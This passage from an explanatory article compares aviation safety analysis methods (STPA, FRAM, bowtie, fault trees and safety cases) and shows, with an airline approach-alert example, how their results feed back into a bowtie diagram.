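| Finding unknown scenarios | STPA, with FRAM where timing and workload matter | Ask why the alert might sound, stay silent or stop at the wrong moment | How often each scenario occurs |
| Explaining barriers to operators | Qualitative bowtie | Show pilots that most of the barriers depend on the flying pilot | Feedback and many shared causes |
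| Calculating frequencies | Fault and event trees, or a Bayesian network where barriers fail together | Estimate top events a year | Scenarios that nobody has entered |
| Monitoring in service | Bowtie with safety indicators | Count missed demands and ignored alerts each month | Harm on a path without an indicator |
| Persuading a regulator | Safety case based on the other analyses | Connect each claim to its tests and assumptions | Anything the other analyses missed |

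Regulators use bowties for the second purpose. *Using our bowtie risk analysis*, from Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, gives operators ready-made diagrams for risks such as runway excursions and mid-air collisions, so they can judge how well their own controls work. It also has separate bowties for human, technical and organisational problems, which often appear as escalation factors in the other diagrams.

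Published advice differs on which method to use first when combining bowtie analysis with STPA. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* recommends starting with a bowtie and using STPA for the complex parts, because STPA takes a long time to learn and apply. *STPA and Bowtie risk analysis study for centralized and hierarchical control architectures* (2020), which covers groups of mobile robots, uses STPA first to find scenarios and then a bowtie to evaluate and classify them.

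It makes sense to start with either a bowtie or STPA. Starting with a bowtie saves time when an organisation already understands most of its operation. The airline understands its landing approaches this well, so it can keep its bowtie and limit the STPA to the alert and the people who use it. STPA is a better starting point for a new system whose barriers nobody has chosen yet.

The airline then has to put the results back on the diagram. The wrong-runway scenario becomes an escalation factor that weakens the "detect" step, with a display of the runway in use as its safeguard. The alert that ends too soon weakens the "decide" step, and engineers can prevent it by keeping the alert on until the aircraft's speed, descent rate and position are all back within limits. To handle the conflict with the controller's speed instruction, crews need a procedure that specifies which to follow, and simulator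 sessions to practise it. If a scenario doesn't fit on any path, as with the variations in timing, the airline should keep the FRAM model beside the bowtie and refer to it in the safety case.
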